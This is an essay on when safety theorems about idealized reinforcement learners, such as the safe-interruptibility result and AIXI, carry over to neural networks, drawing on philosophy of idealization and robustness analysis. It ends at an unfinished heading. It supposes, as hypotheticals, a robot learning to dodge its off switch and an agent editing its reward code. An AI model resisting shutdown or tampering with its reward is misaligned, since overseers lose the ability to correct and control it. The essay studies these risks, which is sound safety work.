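# When safety results proved for idealized agents hold for practical AI systems

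## Idealized agents and the learners built in practice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behavior to score higher. Researchers in AI safety have proved theorems about such systems, for instance that a certain learner will not come to resist its off switch. Nearly all of these theorems describe simplified learners, which store a separate number for every situation, or practice forever, or have unlimited computing power. These assumptions are idealizations, meaning that researchers know they are false of any real system but adopt them because they make the mathematics possible. The systems that companies build are neural networks, and their training lasts weeks or months and breaks most of these assumptions. The question is when a result about a simplified learner also holds, at least roughly,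 for a neural network.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong proved that a learner using a rule called Q-learning can be interrupted repeatedly during training and still end up acting as if no one would ever interrupt it again. An engineer might use the same rule to train a neural network that steers a hospital delivery robot with an off switch. Does the proof guarantee that the robot will not learn to dodge the nurses who press the switch?

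Read literally, the theorem does not apply to the robot. Its proof assumes a finite list of situations, unlimited practice in each, and a table with room for them all. The robot has camera images, a few months of practice, and a network instead of a table. But the reason the theorem is true might still hold for the robot. Judging whether it does requires knowing what the rule does and what each assumption contributes to the proof.

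### Agents, environments and rewards

Murphy's (2024) overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, starts with an agent and an environment. The agent is whatever learns and acts, here the robot's control program. The environment is what the agent interacts with, such as corridors, doors and patients. At each step the environment is in some state (the robot's position, its battery level and the parcels it carries). The agent picks an action, then receives a new state and a reward, a number the engineer has chosen to measure progress. The agent's policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state.

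The agent's goal is to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a slight reason to hurry. With γ at 0.9, the same reward is worth only about 0.21 after 15 steps. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is myopic. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

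A Markov decision process is an environment in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Specifying one means listing the states, the actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and the rewards. Most theorems about reinforcement learners concern agents in such a process.

The hospital robot's environment may not be Markov. Its camera may show the same door from two different corridors, so the robot can't determine its location from the current image alone. Murphy points out that treating the entire past as the state always restores the Markov property. But a complete history never repeats, so the agent never visits the same state twice, and proofs that rely on repeated visits no longer apply.

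Language models are in this position. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy as the model itself, since it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts.

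### Q-learning and Sarsa

Many learners work by estimating how good each action is. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. An agent that has the correct Q-values for the best policy can act well simply by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

Q-learning builds up these numbers from experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′. The update is

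Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′. The first two terms in the bracket make up a fresh estimate, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting the old value leaves the error, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects at once.

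The other rule is Sarsa, whose name spells out the five things it uses: s, a, r, s′, a′. Its update has no maximum:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action that the agent really takes next, good or bad.

Q-learning and Sarsa can update a value differently after the same experience. Suppose the old value is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. In the new state the best action has value 2, but the agent takes one with value 0. Q-learning uses the best action's value, so its new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and it moves the old value a tenth of the way there, to 0.73. Sarsa uses the value of the action taken, so its new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and it moves the old value a tenth of the way there, to 0.55.

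An agent usually takes the worse action because it is exploring. In a common scheme, it chooses at random a small fraction of the time, since otherwise it might never discover that a neglected action is good. Q-learning ignores these random moves when it estimates future reward, and learns the value of a policy that always takes the action that looks best. It is called off-policy because this is not the policy it follows. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy it follows, including the random moves.

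A standard teaching example shows the difference in behavior. The agent crosses a grid where each step gives a reward of −1, the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff, and a fall gives −100. Q-learning learns values that favor the edge, which is correct for an agent that never moves at random. During training, however, the agent sometimes does, so it keeps falling off. Sarsa's values take the random moves into account, and it settles on a longer path away from the cliff. If the random moves gradually die out while the agent still tries every action in every state again and again, both rules reach the best policy.

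If the worse action happens because a nurse presses the switch, Sarsa's 0.55 reflects the nurse's interruptions and Q-learning's 0.73 does not. This difference is the core of the interruptibility result. Because Q-learning is off-policy, an engineer can also train it on old logs or on the experience of earlier versions of the robot.

### Tables and neural networks

So far Q has been a table with one cell for each pair of state and action. A grid of 1,000 squares with four moves needs 4,000 cells. When the learner changes one cell, the others stay the same, which is convenient. But the table holds no information about a state the learner has not visited, even if it has visited many similar ones.

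In function approximation, a neural network replaces the table. The network takes in the state, such as a camera image, and computes the values from a shared set of numbers called weights. Training it by the Q-learning rule means adjusting the weights to shrink the square of the error in the bracket above. The deep Q-network of 2015 learned in this way to outplay humans at various Atari games from screen images alone.

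Because a network shares weights across states, it can handle a corridor it has never seen, but the proofs no longer apply. An update made for one state changes the values of many others. The fresh estimate in the bracket comes from the same weights, so every correction also shifts the target for the next one. Murphy describes the network as "chasing its own tail". The values can then grow without bound, even where a table's values would have settled.

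When an agent's values are stored in a table, the number of visits to a state affects how fast its values settle but not what they settle to. A network that cannot fit every state exactly fits the most visited states better, at the expense of the others. This matters for safety results because anything that changes where the agent spends its time, including an operator with an off switch, can change the values it learns, even if the learning rule leaves the operator out of each individual update.

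### Training the policy directly

Q-learning and Sarsa are value-based: they estimate values and derive the policy from them. Policy-gradient methods skip that step and adjust the policy's own weights. The simplest is REINFORCE. The agent plays through an episode and adds up the discounted reward G that followed each action it took. Then it changes the weights by

η × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, η is a learning rate, and the symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to move the weights so that this probability rises fastest. If G is positive the action becomes more likely, and if G is negative less so.

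In practice, engineers subtract a baseline from G, typically an estimate of the reward expected from that state. Suppose a language model is solving mathematics problems, and a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model normally gets 60 percent of such problems right, the baseline is 0.6. A correct answer then raises the probability of its tokens with weight 0.4, and a wrong answer lowers the probability of its tokens with weight 0.6. Many methods learn a separate set of value estimates to use as the baseline, so the two families overlap.

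Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods when they train language models with rewards. These methods include PPO and GRPO, the best-known of the algorithms that Murphy catalogues for this purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning is the basis of modern reasoning models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recipe as training a network to predict text and then using it as the starting point for the policy. Value-based training of language models is also possible. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares a policy-gradient objective with a Q-learning objective that treats the network's raw output scores as Q-values.

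The choice of family matters for the engineer with the off switch. A plain policy-gradient method is on-policy, so G is whatever the agent actually collected, including during interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe to interrupt. Their theorem therefore applies less directly to a developer who trains a language model with PPO than to the hospital engineer, who at least uses the rule that the theorem is about.

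### Kolmogorov complexity and AIXI

Other safety results concern an agent that is idealized in a different way. It needs no finite list of states and can handle any environment that a computer could simulate, but it requires infinite computing power.

The construction begins with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list can produce them. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find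 and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits, but that string's complexity would then be far below a million bits.

The universal prior turns this measure into probabilities. A prior is a set of weights that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. The hypotheses here are programs, and a program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ, which is the chance of spelling it out with ℓ coin tosses. A 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Several programs may describe the same environment, and the shortest contributes the most weight, so environments of low Kolmogorov complexity start with much more weight than complex ones.

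AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, is the agent that plans with this prior. With most subscripts left out, its choice of action at time t is

argmax Σ … max Σ [ rₜ + … + rₘ ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs p that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards seen so far, followed by one imagined continuation. The square bracket is the total reward in that continuation, from now until some horizon m. In the alternating symbols to the left, each Σ averages over what the environment might do next and each max picks the best reply. The first of these symbols, argmax, returns the action to take now. The agent therefore takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting every program that fits the past in proportion to its weight and assuming equally good choices at every later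 step.

As a toy example, suppose only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The longer predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. With one step to go, the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI goes left. If the reward turns out to be 0, AIXI discards the shorter program and goes right from then on.

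*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may still do better in any particular environment. AIXI also does not always explore enough to eventually find the best behavior, which is why Orseau and Armstrong used a different idealized agent when they extended their theorem to general computable environments.

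Nobody can build AIXI because it is uncomputable. Some approximations restrict the class of hypotheses, and others train a neural network to predict the output of random programs. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text is also a bounded approximation of universal prediction. That would make theorems about AIXI more applicable to present systems than they appear. But the argument covers only AIXI's predictor, not its planner, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how far reinforcement learning teaches models to plan as AIXI's formula requires. They also concede that theory of this kind has not been the main driver of modern AI.

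### The assumptions that recur

The same few idealizations recur in safety theorems, though no single theorem needs them all. Results about tabular learners rely on finite states and unlimited experience. Those about AIXI and its relatives don't require finite states, but they require far more computation.

- Finitely many states. A table needs a finite list. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which a robot at the bottom of a stairwell cannot.
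- Infinite exploration. The learner tries every action in every state without end, the disastrous ones included, which is an awkward thing to require in a proof about safety. A real network meets a tiny fraction of the situations it might face.
- Convergence in the limit. The theorem describes where the learner ends up after infinite time, often with no estimate of how close it is after a million steps. The proofs also want learning rates that add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite, as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on do. A constant rate fails the condition, and engineers seldom choose schedules that meet it.
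- Unlimited computation. AIXI is the extreme case, but much humbler problems are out of reach too. Even when the agent knows exactly how its environment works and merely cannot see all of it, Murphy calls computing the best policy "wildly intractable".
- Realizability. The true environment is among the hypotheses that the learner considers. Given this, Meulemans and colleagues explain, a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the truth even in a world that keeps changing. AIXI meets the condition by considering every computable environment, and loses it again once the environment contains another AIXI, since that agent is not computable. A practical learner has a far narrower range of hypotheses and usually no guarantee that the truth is in it.
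- Exact optimality. Some theorems concern the policy that collects the most reward possible, and training yields one that collects a good deal. A policy that falls short by 1 percent may still behave quite differently from the optimal one in rare situations, and those are often the situations that a safety result is about.
- A clean boundary between agent and world. In the standard theory the agent receives observations and sends out actions, and nothing in the environment can touch its program, its memory or the calculation of its reward. A deployed language model runs on servers inside the world it acts on. The code that computes a reward in training is a file on some computer, and an agent with enough access to that computer could edit it.

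## What philosophers say about reasoning from false assumptions

None of the assumptions on that list is true of the systems people build, but this alone does not make the theorems useless. Physicists treat the Earth as a point when they calculate its orbit, and they get the orbit right. But Einstein's model of a universe that neither expands nor contracts failed. Philosophers of science have long argued about what separates the successes from the failures. Michael Weisberg surveyed three decades of this work in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) and found little agreement about what justifies a deliberately false assumption.

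### Distort now, correct later

In 1985 Ernan McMullin proposed that a false assumption is acceptable if scientists can later correct it and the result still holds. He called this kind of simplification Galilean idealization, after Galileo, who ignored air resistance when he studied falling bodies. The scientist first simplifies a problem enough to solve it, then puts the complications back a few at a time.

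*De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) re-examines one of McMullin's examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. In the model, an electron orbits a nucleus that never moves, and it obeys Newton's laws even though it travels fast enough for relativity to matter. The model still gave a good value for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of the light hydrogen emits. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model. His version adjusted Bohr's energies slightly and predicted the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines, which Bohr's had missed. It reduced to Bohr's model for an electron much slower than light, so Bohr's success did not depend on ignoring relativity.

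A correction can also show where an idealization fails. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. It treats molecules as points that exert no force on one another. Van der Waals's equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

adds a number a for the attraction between molecules and a number b for the space they take up. With a and b both at zero, it is the ideal gas law again. For a mole of carbon dioxide at room temperature in a 25-liter container, the two equations give pressures less than half a percent apart. In a quarter of a liter, the ideal gas law gives about 100 times atmospheric pressure and van der Waals's equation only about 60. An engineer who knows this can use the simpler law for a room and avoid it for a pressurized tank.

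Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object in *Deidealization* (2019) that models are less flexible than this picture suggests. Scientists seldom simplify a full description of the world step by step, so there are usually no steps to reverse. More often they start with a simple model and build on it. Luo and Chua accept the point, but think it counts only against the demand that scientists recover a complete description, which nobody ever has. Sommerfeld's model was itself idealized, since it treated the nucleus as having no internal parts, but it was still realistic enough to check Bohr's.

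### Falsehoods that make no difference

Weisberg distinguished Galilean idealization from two other kinds in *Three Kinds of Idealization*. In minimalist idealization, scientists include only the main causes of a phenomenon and don't plan to add the others later. In multiple-models idealization, they use several models that contradict one another for different purposes, as weather forecasters do.

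Michael Strevens developed the best-known account of the minimalist kind. He holds that an idealization is harmless when it falsifies only things that make no difference to the result. A factor makes no difference if a correct causal model still implies the phenomenon after the factor is removed, and a scientist can then safely describe that factor falsely. For example, the usual explanation of why halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure assumes that the molecules never collide. They do collide, but a gas at low pressure behaves as though they didn't. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober proposed a looser test, on which an idealization is harmless if correcting it would hardly change the predicted value.

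Either test would be useful for a safety theorem. Orseau and Armstrong's result clearly depends on Q-learning being off-policy, because the nurse's interruptions affect the values Sarsa learns. It is harder to determine whether the result also depends on the table. The proof uses the table, but a result can hold under fewer assumptions than its first proof used. However, Strevens's test starts from a correct causal model, and an engineer who had one for a trained neural network would have little need for the theorem.

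### Models that are wrong throughout

In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Rice (2018) argues that many of the best scientific models fail Strevens's test. Physicists explain some patterns of fluid flow with a lattice gas, a model in which point particles move in only six directions, along the lines of a hexagonal grid. When particles meet with zero total momentum, they turn by 60 degrees. Nothing in a real fluid works like this, but with enough particles, the model still reproduces much of the large-scale behavior of real fluids.

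Rice's other main example is a model of eiders, sea ducks that dive for mussels in the Arctic winter. The ducks dive most at the start and end of each foraging period, when the currents are strong and each dive yields the least net energy. Joel Heath and colleagues divided a tidal cycle of 372 minutes into one-minute steps. In each step, a duck could rest on the water, dive, or climb onto the ice. The model included the current, the contents of the duck's stomach and its energy reserves. The schedule that gained the most energy over the whole cycle matched the ducks' real behavior better than the predictions of models that considered only the time available or only the net energy from each dive. This was partly because a duck has to digest one meal before it can use the next.

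Biologists who treat that schedule as a product of evolution typically assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction, offspring identical to their parents and selection pressures that never change. A follower of Strevens could say that these assumptions merely set aside irrelevant factors such as chance. Rice replies that the assumptions misdescribe natural selection itself, which is supposed to cause the behavior.

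Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, traces the problem to the assumption that models can be separated into true and false parts. Strevens's approach needs this separation. It also needs the real system's relevant features to be separable from its irrelevant ones, and the model's true parts to match the relevant features. Some philosophers have relaxed this, asking only that a model get the most important causes roughly right. Rice answers that the lattice gas and the evolutionary models drastically distort those causes too.

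Rice instead appeals to universality, the fact that very different systems can behave alike on a large scale. For instance, the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve almost regardless of what the quantities are. Pools of meltwater on Arctic ice are another example. When a pool reaches about 100 square meters, its outline changes from simple to highly convoluted, and its fractal dimension, a measure of how intricate the outline is, rises from 1 to about 2. Researchers found this pattern in hundreds of thousands of pools, which let them use mathematics from the physics of phase transitions. Rice holds that a thoroughly false model can be a good guide to a behavior if the model and the real system both belong to the group of systems that share that behavior.

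Somebody still has to show that the idealized model and the real system belong to the same group. A theorem shows this for bell curves, and observations show it for meltwater. In both cases, the evidence is that the details don't affect the behavior in question, which is close to what Strevens wanted. Rice has shown that scientists don't have to establish this separately for each assumption. But the fact that a tabular learner and a neural network both use the Q-learning rule isn't enough to show that they will respond to an off switch in the same way.

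Luo and Chua agree with Rice that scientists often cannot correct a model's assumptions individually, and they describe another way to check the model. The first mathematical models of black holes were perfectly symmetrical and contained singularities, places where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry was responsible for the singularities. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions. They used different mathematics instead of making the old models gradually less symmetrical, and they even defined a singularity differently, as a point where a path through space and time ends abruptly. The old prediction gained support because a recognizably similar feature appeared in more realistic models.

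Angela Potochnik goes further in *Abandoning Veritism*, arguing that false assumptions help scientists understand the world because they are false. Game theorists explain cooperation among both governments and bacteria by assuming that strategies spread in proportion to their success. A model that included the real genetics of bacteria would describe bacteria more accurately, but it would hide the pattern they share with governments. Potochnik still requires explanations to be accurate to some degree. Her argument is a good reason to study idealized learners, since a theorem can show why a kind of behavior arises. But the hospital engineer also needs a prediction about one robot, and a model can explain a kind of behavior without being accurate enough to predict what that robot will do.

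### A limit of properties and a property of the limit

Many safety theorems involve something infinite, which creates its own difficulty. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) explains it by distinguishing approximations from idealizations. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealization is a second system, usually imaginary, whose properties inexactly describe the real one. For example, the formula v = gt (speed equals gravitational acceleration times time) is an approximation for the early fall of a stone through thin air. A physicist who introduces an imaginary stone falling in a vacuum, for which the formula is exactly true, has turned the approximation into an idealization.

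With an infinite system, this last step can fail. Norton considers a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 and length a with half a sphere on each end. Its surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. As the capsule gets longer, the ends matter less, and the ratio of surface area to volume tends to 2. An infinite cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealization of a long capsule.

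Stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction produces an ellipsoid whose tips are a distance a from its center. Its volume is 4πa/3, and for large a its surface area is close to π²a, so the ratio of area to volume tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. But the ellipsoid approaches the same infinite cylinder as before, which has a ratio of 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give an answer 15 percent too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further would not reduce the error. This is because the ellipsoid, unlike the cylinder, tapers along its whole length. Halfway from the center to the tip, its radius is about 0.87, however long it is.

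As a sphere of radius r grows in every direction, its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/r, tends to 0. But there is no infinite sphere, because every point on its surface would have to be infinitely far from its center.

| Shape | Ratio when a or r is 10 | Ratio when a or r is 100 | Limit of the ratio | Ratio of the limit shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Ellipsoid | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2 |
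| Sphere | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 | No such shape |

Infinite systems in physics can differ even more from finite ones. A finite row of weights joined by springs stays at rest until something pushes it. For an infinite row, the same equations allow the weights to start moving on their own, which violates conservation of energy. Physicists who use such models add extra conditions to rule this out. Norton concludes more generally that where an infinite model and the finite systems differ, the infinite model has to change.

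### Boiling water and the infinite limit

In 2004 John Earman proposed that an effect in an idealized model is not real if it disappears once scientists remove the idealizations. Philosophers call this Earman's principle. *Not Quite Killing It* (2025) gives a positive version, in which a model supports a conclusion about a real system only if the conclusion stays roughly true when the model's assumptions are only roughly true.

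*The Black Hole Idealization Paradox* (2024) discusses an idealization that is unusually hard to remove. Stephen Hawking's derivation of black hole radiation assumes a spacetime with certain properties. But a black hole that radiates eventually evaporates, and a spacetime in which that happens lacks those properties, so the conclusion contradicts the assumptions that led to it. The assumptions of the interruptibility proof can clash in a similar way, because a robot that explores forever will eventually end up at the bottom of the stairwell, unable to get back up.

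Boiling looks like a counterexample to Earman's principle. In the standard mathematical treatment, a phase transition such as water turning to steam is a point where certain quantities change abruptly. When physicists derive these quantities from the behavior of molecules, they find that the change is abrupt only if the number of molecules is infinite, and smooth for any finite number. Real water has finitely many molecules, so it has no phase transition in this strict sense, yet it boils. Robert Batterman concluded that the infinite limit is indispensable, and wrote in 2010 that "no de-idealizing story is possible even in principle". He had earlier described real systems as having genuine physical discontinuities, but he came to regard that wording as sloppy and spoke of a qualitative change instead.

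Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, replies that a weaker form of the behavior already appears before the limit, and that only this weaker form is physically real. Norton illustrates the idea with the curve (x/L)²ⁿ. When n is 100, the curve's height is less than a billionth at x = 0.9L and about 190 million at x = 1.1L. The curve looks vertical near x = L, but it is smooth for every finite n. A full kettle holds more than 10²⁵ molecules, so the change from water to steam is too sharp to distinguish from a jump. In very small samples, experimenters do see a more gradual change. Norton adds that observing a true jump in real water would refute the theory that water consists of finitely many molecules.

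Rice sides with Batterman because the infinite limit lets physicists use renormalization, a method that shows which molecular details are irrelevant. But Norton argues that renormalization calculations must concern finite systems. The method repeatedly groups particles together and requires a certain quantity to stay the same. In an infinite system that quantity is zero or infinite, so the requirement is empty. Whoever is right about the explanation of boiling, Butterfield's reply is enough to answer the narrower question of whether results transfer from the infinite model to real systems. Real water behaves almost exactly as the infinite model predicts because large finite collections of molecules already do.

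*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* (2013) calls this idea Butterfield's Principle and discusses it alongside Earman's. One of Butterfield's simpler examples, Henri Poincaré's roulette wheel, shows what it requires. The wheel has N equal sections, alternately red and black, and is badly biased, so that the chance of the ball stopping at a given point rises steadily from zero at the start of the circle to a maximum at the end. With two sections, red first, the chance of red is only 25 percent. With 36 sections it is 48.6 percent. In general it is 1/2 − 1/(2N), which approaches one half as N grows but never reaches it. No wheel has infinitely many sections, and even a large finite number would make each section smaller than an atom. Using the infinite limit does no harm, because the chances are nearly even at 36 sections and the formula gives the remaining error.

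### Theorems about infinite time and computation

To be useful for practical systems, a safety theorem about a learner with unlimited time or computation must include a statement about finite stages, ideally with a rate. Suppose a proof shows only that a learner eventually stops resisting its off switch. A learner that resists for the first 10¹⁰⁰ steps and then stops for good would satisfy the theorem, but it would resist for the whole time it was in use.

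If the proof also shows that the chance of resistance at step t is at most 1/√t, the engineer knows that after a million steps it is at most one in a thousand. But the constant matters as well as the rate. If the bound is 1,000/√t, it equals 1 after a million steps, which guarantees nothing, and the engineer has to wait a trillion steps to get the same one-in-a-thousand limit. Physicists are in a better position when they replace sin θ with θ to describe a pendulum. They know the error is about 0.005 percent at 1 degree and nearly 5 percent at 30 degrees, so they can decide whether the approximation is accurate enough.

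The ellipsoid's problem can also arise for a learner, whose behavior may never converge to an ideal agent's even if its value estimates do. Suppose that after t steps, a robot estimates the value of letting a nurse press the switch as 1 and the value of dodging her as 1 + 1/t. The estimates converge to a tie. An ideal robot that has the limiting values and settles ties in the nurse's favor lets her press the switch. The learning robot takes the action with the higher estimate, so it dodges her at every step.

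This cannot happen if the best action is better than every other action by some margin in the limit and every estimate differs from its final value by less than half that margin. In that case, the robot already chooses correctly. A theorem about values therefore supports a conclusion about behavior only when combined with a margin and an estimate of the remaining error. Likewise, a proof about AIXI, which is a limit system in Norton's sense, does not automatically cover the computable agents that approximate it.

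When no rate is available, measurement can partly substitute for one. Luo and Chua count it as another way to justify an idealized model, and it was the main reason physicists first took Bohr's atom seriously, since the predicted Rydberg constant matched the measured one. For a safety theorem, the equivalent is to train a network and check whether it behaves as the theorem predicts. This evidence is weaker than a proof with a rate because it covers only the conditions tested, and physicists eventually abandoned Bohr's model despite its early success.

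Some assumptions don't involve a limit. An engineer can lengthen a training run from a thousand steps to a million and watch the error shrink, but no obvious number measures how far a neural network is from a lookup table. For gases, the van der Waals constants a and b measure how far a gas is from an ideal one. The assumption that an agent is separate from the computer it runs on also lacks such a measure. Researchers have to replace assumptions like these with more realistic ones and check whether the result still holds, which is called robustness analysis.

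## Robustness analysis and what it can show

Robustness analysis comes from population biology, where researchers knew that all their models were badly wrong and had no practical way to correct them. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) estimated that a faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists had to simplify, but they couldn't tell whether a result came from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins suggested treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all led to a similar result, he called it a robust theorem.

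His example was the claim that species evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions if their environment is unpredictable, but specialize if it is varied and predictable. Suppose a specialist leaves 2 offspring in wet conditions and 0.1 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 1 in either. If every animal spends half its life in wet patches and half in dry ones, the specialist averages 1.05 offspring and slowly takes over. If instead whole generations are wet or dry at random, each type's offspring numbers multiply from one generation to the next. After one wet generation and one dry one, the specialists have fallen to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 of their original number, while the number of generalists is unchanged.

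Levins derived the claim from a model with two habitats, much like this one, and then from a model with a continuous range of conditions. Both models ignored inheritance, so the best population might have been one that genes cannot produce. His third model therefore included a gene with two variants, and the claim still held.

Levins also described a result that was not robust. Two models implied that species with a higher growth rate have smaller populations on average. One was the logistic equation, in which growth slows as a population nears a ceiling, and the other had many predators and prey but no ceiling. The models agreed because they shared a questionable assumption. Levins noticed that in both, a high growth rate also made an oversized population crash faster, which was never part of what biologists meant by a growth rate. He could reverse the result by adding outside predators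 to the logistic equation. With a ceiling of 1,000 and predators that remove animals at a rate of 0.1, a population with a growth rate of 0.2 settles at 500, and one with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 800.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to every way of finding something out, including experiments, instruments and the senses. People trust that a table is there partly because they feel its edges where they see them. Wimsatt used probability to explain why this kind of agreement is valuable. An argument with 100 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of error, has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error. But if a conclusion has three independent arguments for it, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is only 0.1 percent. If all three instead depend on the same doubtful premise, and nothing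 else can go wrong, the chance that they all fail is still 10 percent. Wimsatt called agreement that comes from a shared premise illusory robustness.

### The Volterra principle

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) turned Levins's proposal into a procedure. The theorist first looks for a result that varied models share, and then for the structure in those models that produces it. Next, the theorist interprets the mathematics as a claim about real things, in the form "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result will follow". Finally, the theorist varies the conditions to find out when the structure no longer produces the result.

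Weisberg's main example began with fish. During the First World War there was less fishing in the Adriatic, and the proportion of predatory fish rose. It fell again when fishing resumed. Umberto D'Ancona, who was studying the fishery statistics, asked the mathematician Vito Volterra for an explanation, as Volterra (1928) later recalled. Volterra's model describes the number of prey, V, and the number of predators, P:

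dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the prey's growth rate without predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, b is the number of new predators per prey caught, and m is the predators' death rate.

Suppose r is 1, a is 0.1, b is 0.5 and m is 0.5. The number of prey is steady when their growth rate of 1 equals their losses to predators, 0.1 × P, which happens at 10 predators. The number of predators is steady when their birth rate, 0.1 × 0.5 × V, equals their death rate of 0.5, which happens at 10 prey. If a poison lowers the prey's growth rate by 0.2 and raises the predators' death rate by 0.2, the balance point moves to 0.8/0.1 = 8 predators and 0.7/0.05 = 14 prey.

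The poison has increased the number of prey, because the predators' needs determine the number of prey at the balance point, and predators that die faster need more food to keep up their numbers. Fishing has the same effect as the poison, so a wartime drop in fishing should favor predators, as D'Ancona had found. The general result is now called the Volterra principle.

In Volterra's model, the predator and prey populations cycle forever around a balance point, which gives their averages. The endless cycles are not robust, because they die out if the model includes even a weak ceiling on the number of prey. Weisberg found that the Volterra principle survives this change. It also survives a limit on how much each predator can eat. The table shows the effect of the same poison in all three models, with a ceiling of 100 prey and a maximum catch of 2 prey per predator per unit of time.

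| Model | Prey at the balance point | Predators at the balance point | Predators per prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's original | 10 → 14 | 10 → 8 | 1.00 → 0.57 |
| With a ceiling on prey | 10 → 14 | 9.0 → 6.9 | 0.90 → 0.49 |
| With a ceiling and a maximum catch | 13.9 → 24.1 | 11.9 → 10.4 | 0.86 → 0.43 |

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguished three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it holds when the numbers in a model change, structural robustness if it holds when the model gains or loses a causal factor, such as a ceiling on prey numbers, and representational robustness if it also holds in a different kind of model. They tested the Volterra principle for representational robustness by simulating individual animals that live and die partly by chance, in one case with a version of the wolf and sheep model that comes with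 NetLogo, a programming tool. The principle still held. This was a demanding test because Volterra's equations allow fractions of an animal, and so underestimate how often small populations die out.

Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, identified more exactly what the principle requires. He replaced the separate equations with one general model. In it, the prey's growth rate and each predator's catch can depend on the number of prey in any way, as long as the growth rate never rises with that number and the catch always does. Räz proved that the poison then always lowers the number of predators per prey at the balance point. All three models in the table are special cases of his.

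The principle can fail if prey breed faster when there are more of them, which Räz considers realistic for small populations. For it to fail in the first row of the table, the prey's growth rate before the poison's effect would have to be more than 75 percent higher at 14 prey than at 10. Weisberg and Reisman therefore stated the principle too broadly, because they required only that more predators mean fewer prey and that more prey mean more predators, and set no condition on how the prey breed.

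Räz also noticed a gap in the argument about the model with a maximum catch. Its populations can cycle without settling, as they do with the numbers in the last row, and Weisberg had not shown that their averages equal the balance point. In that case, the principle may hold for the balance point but not for the actual populations. A theorem about the values a learner would settle on has the same weakness if the learner's training never settles.

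### Whether agreement between false models is evidence

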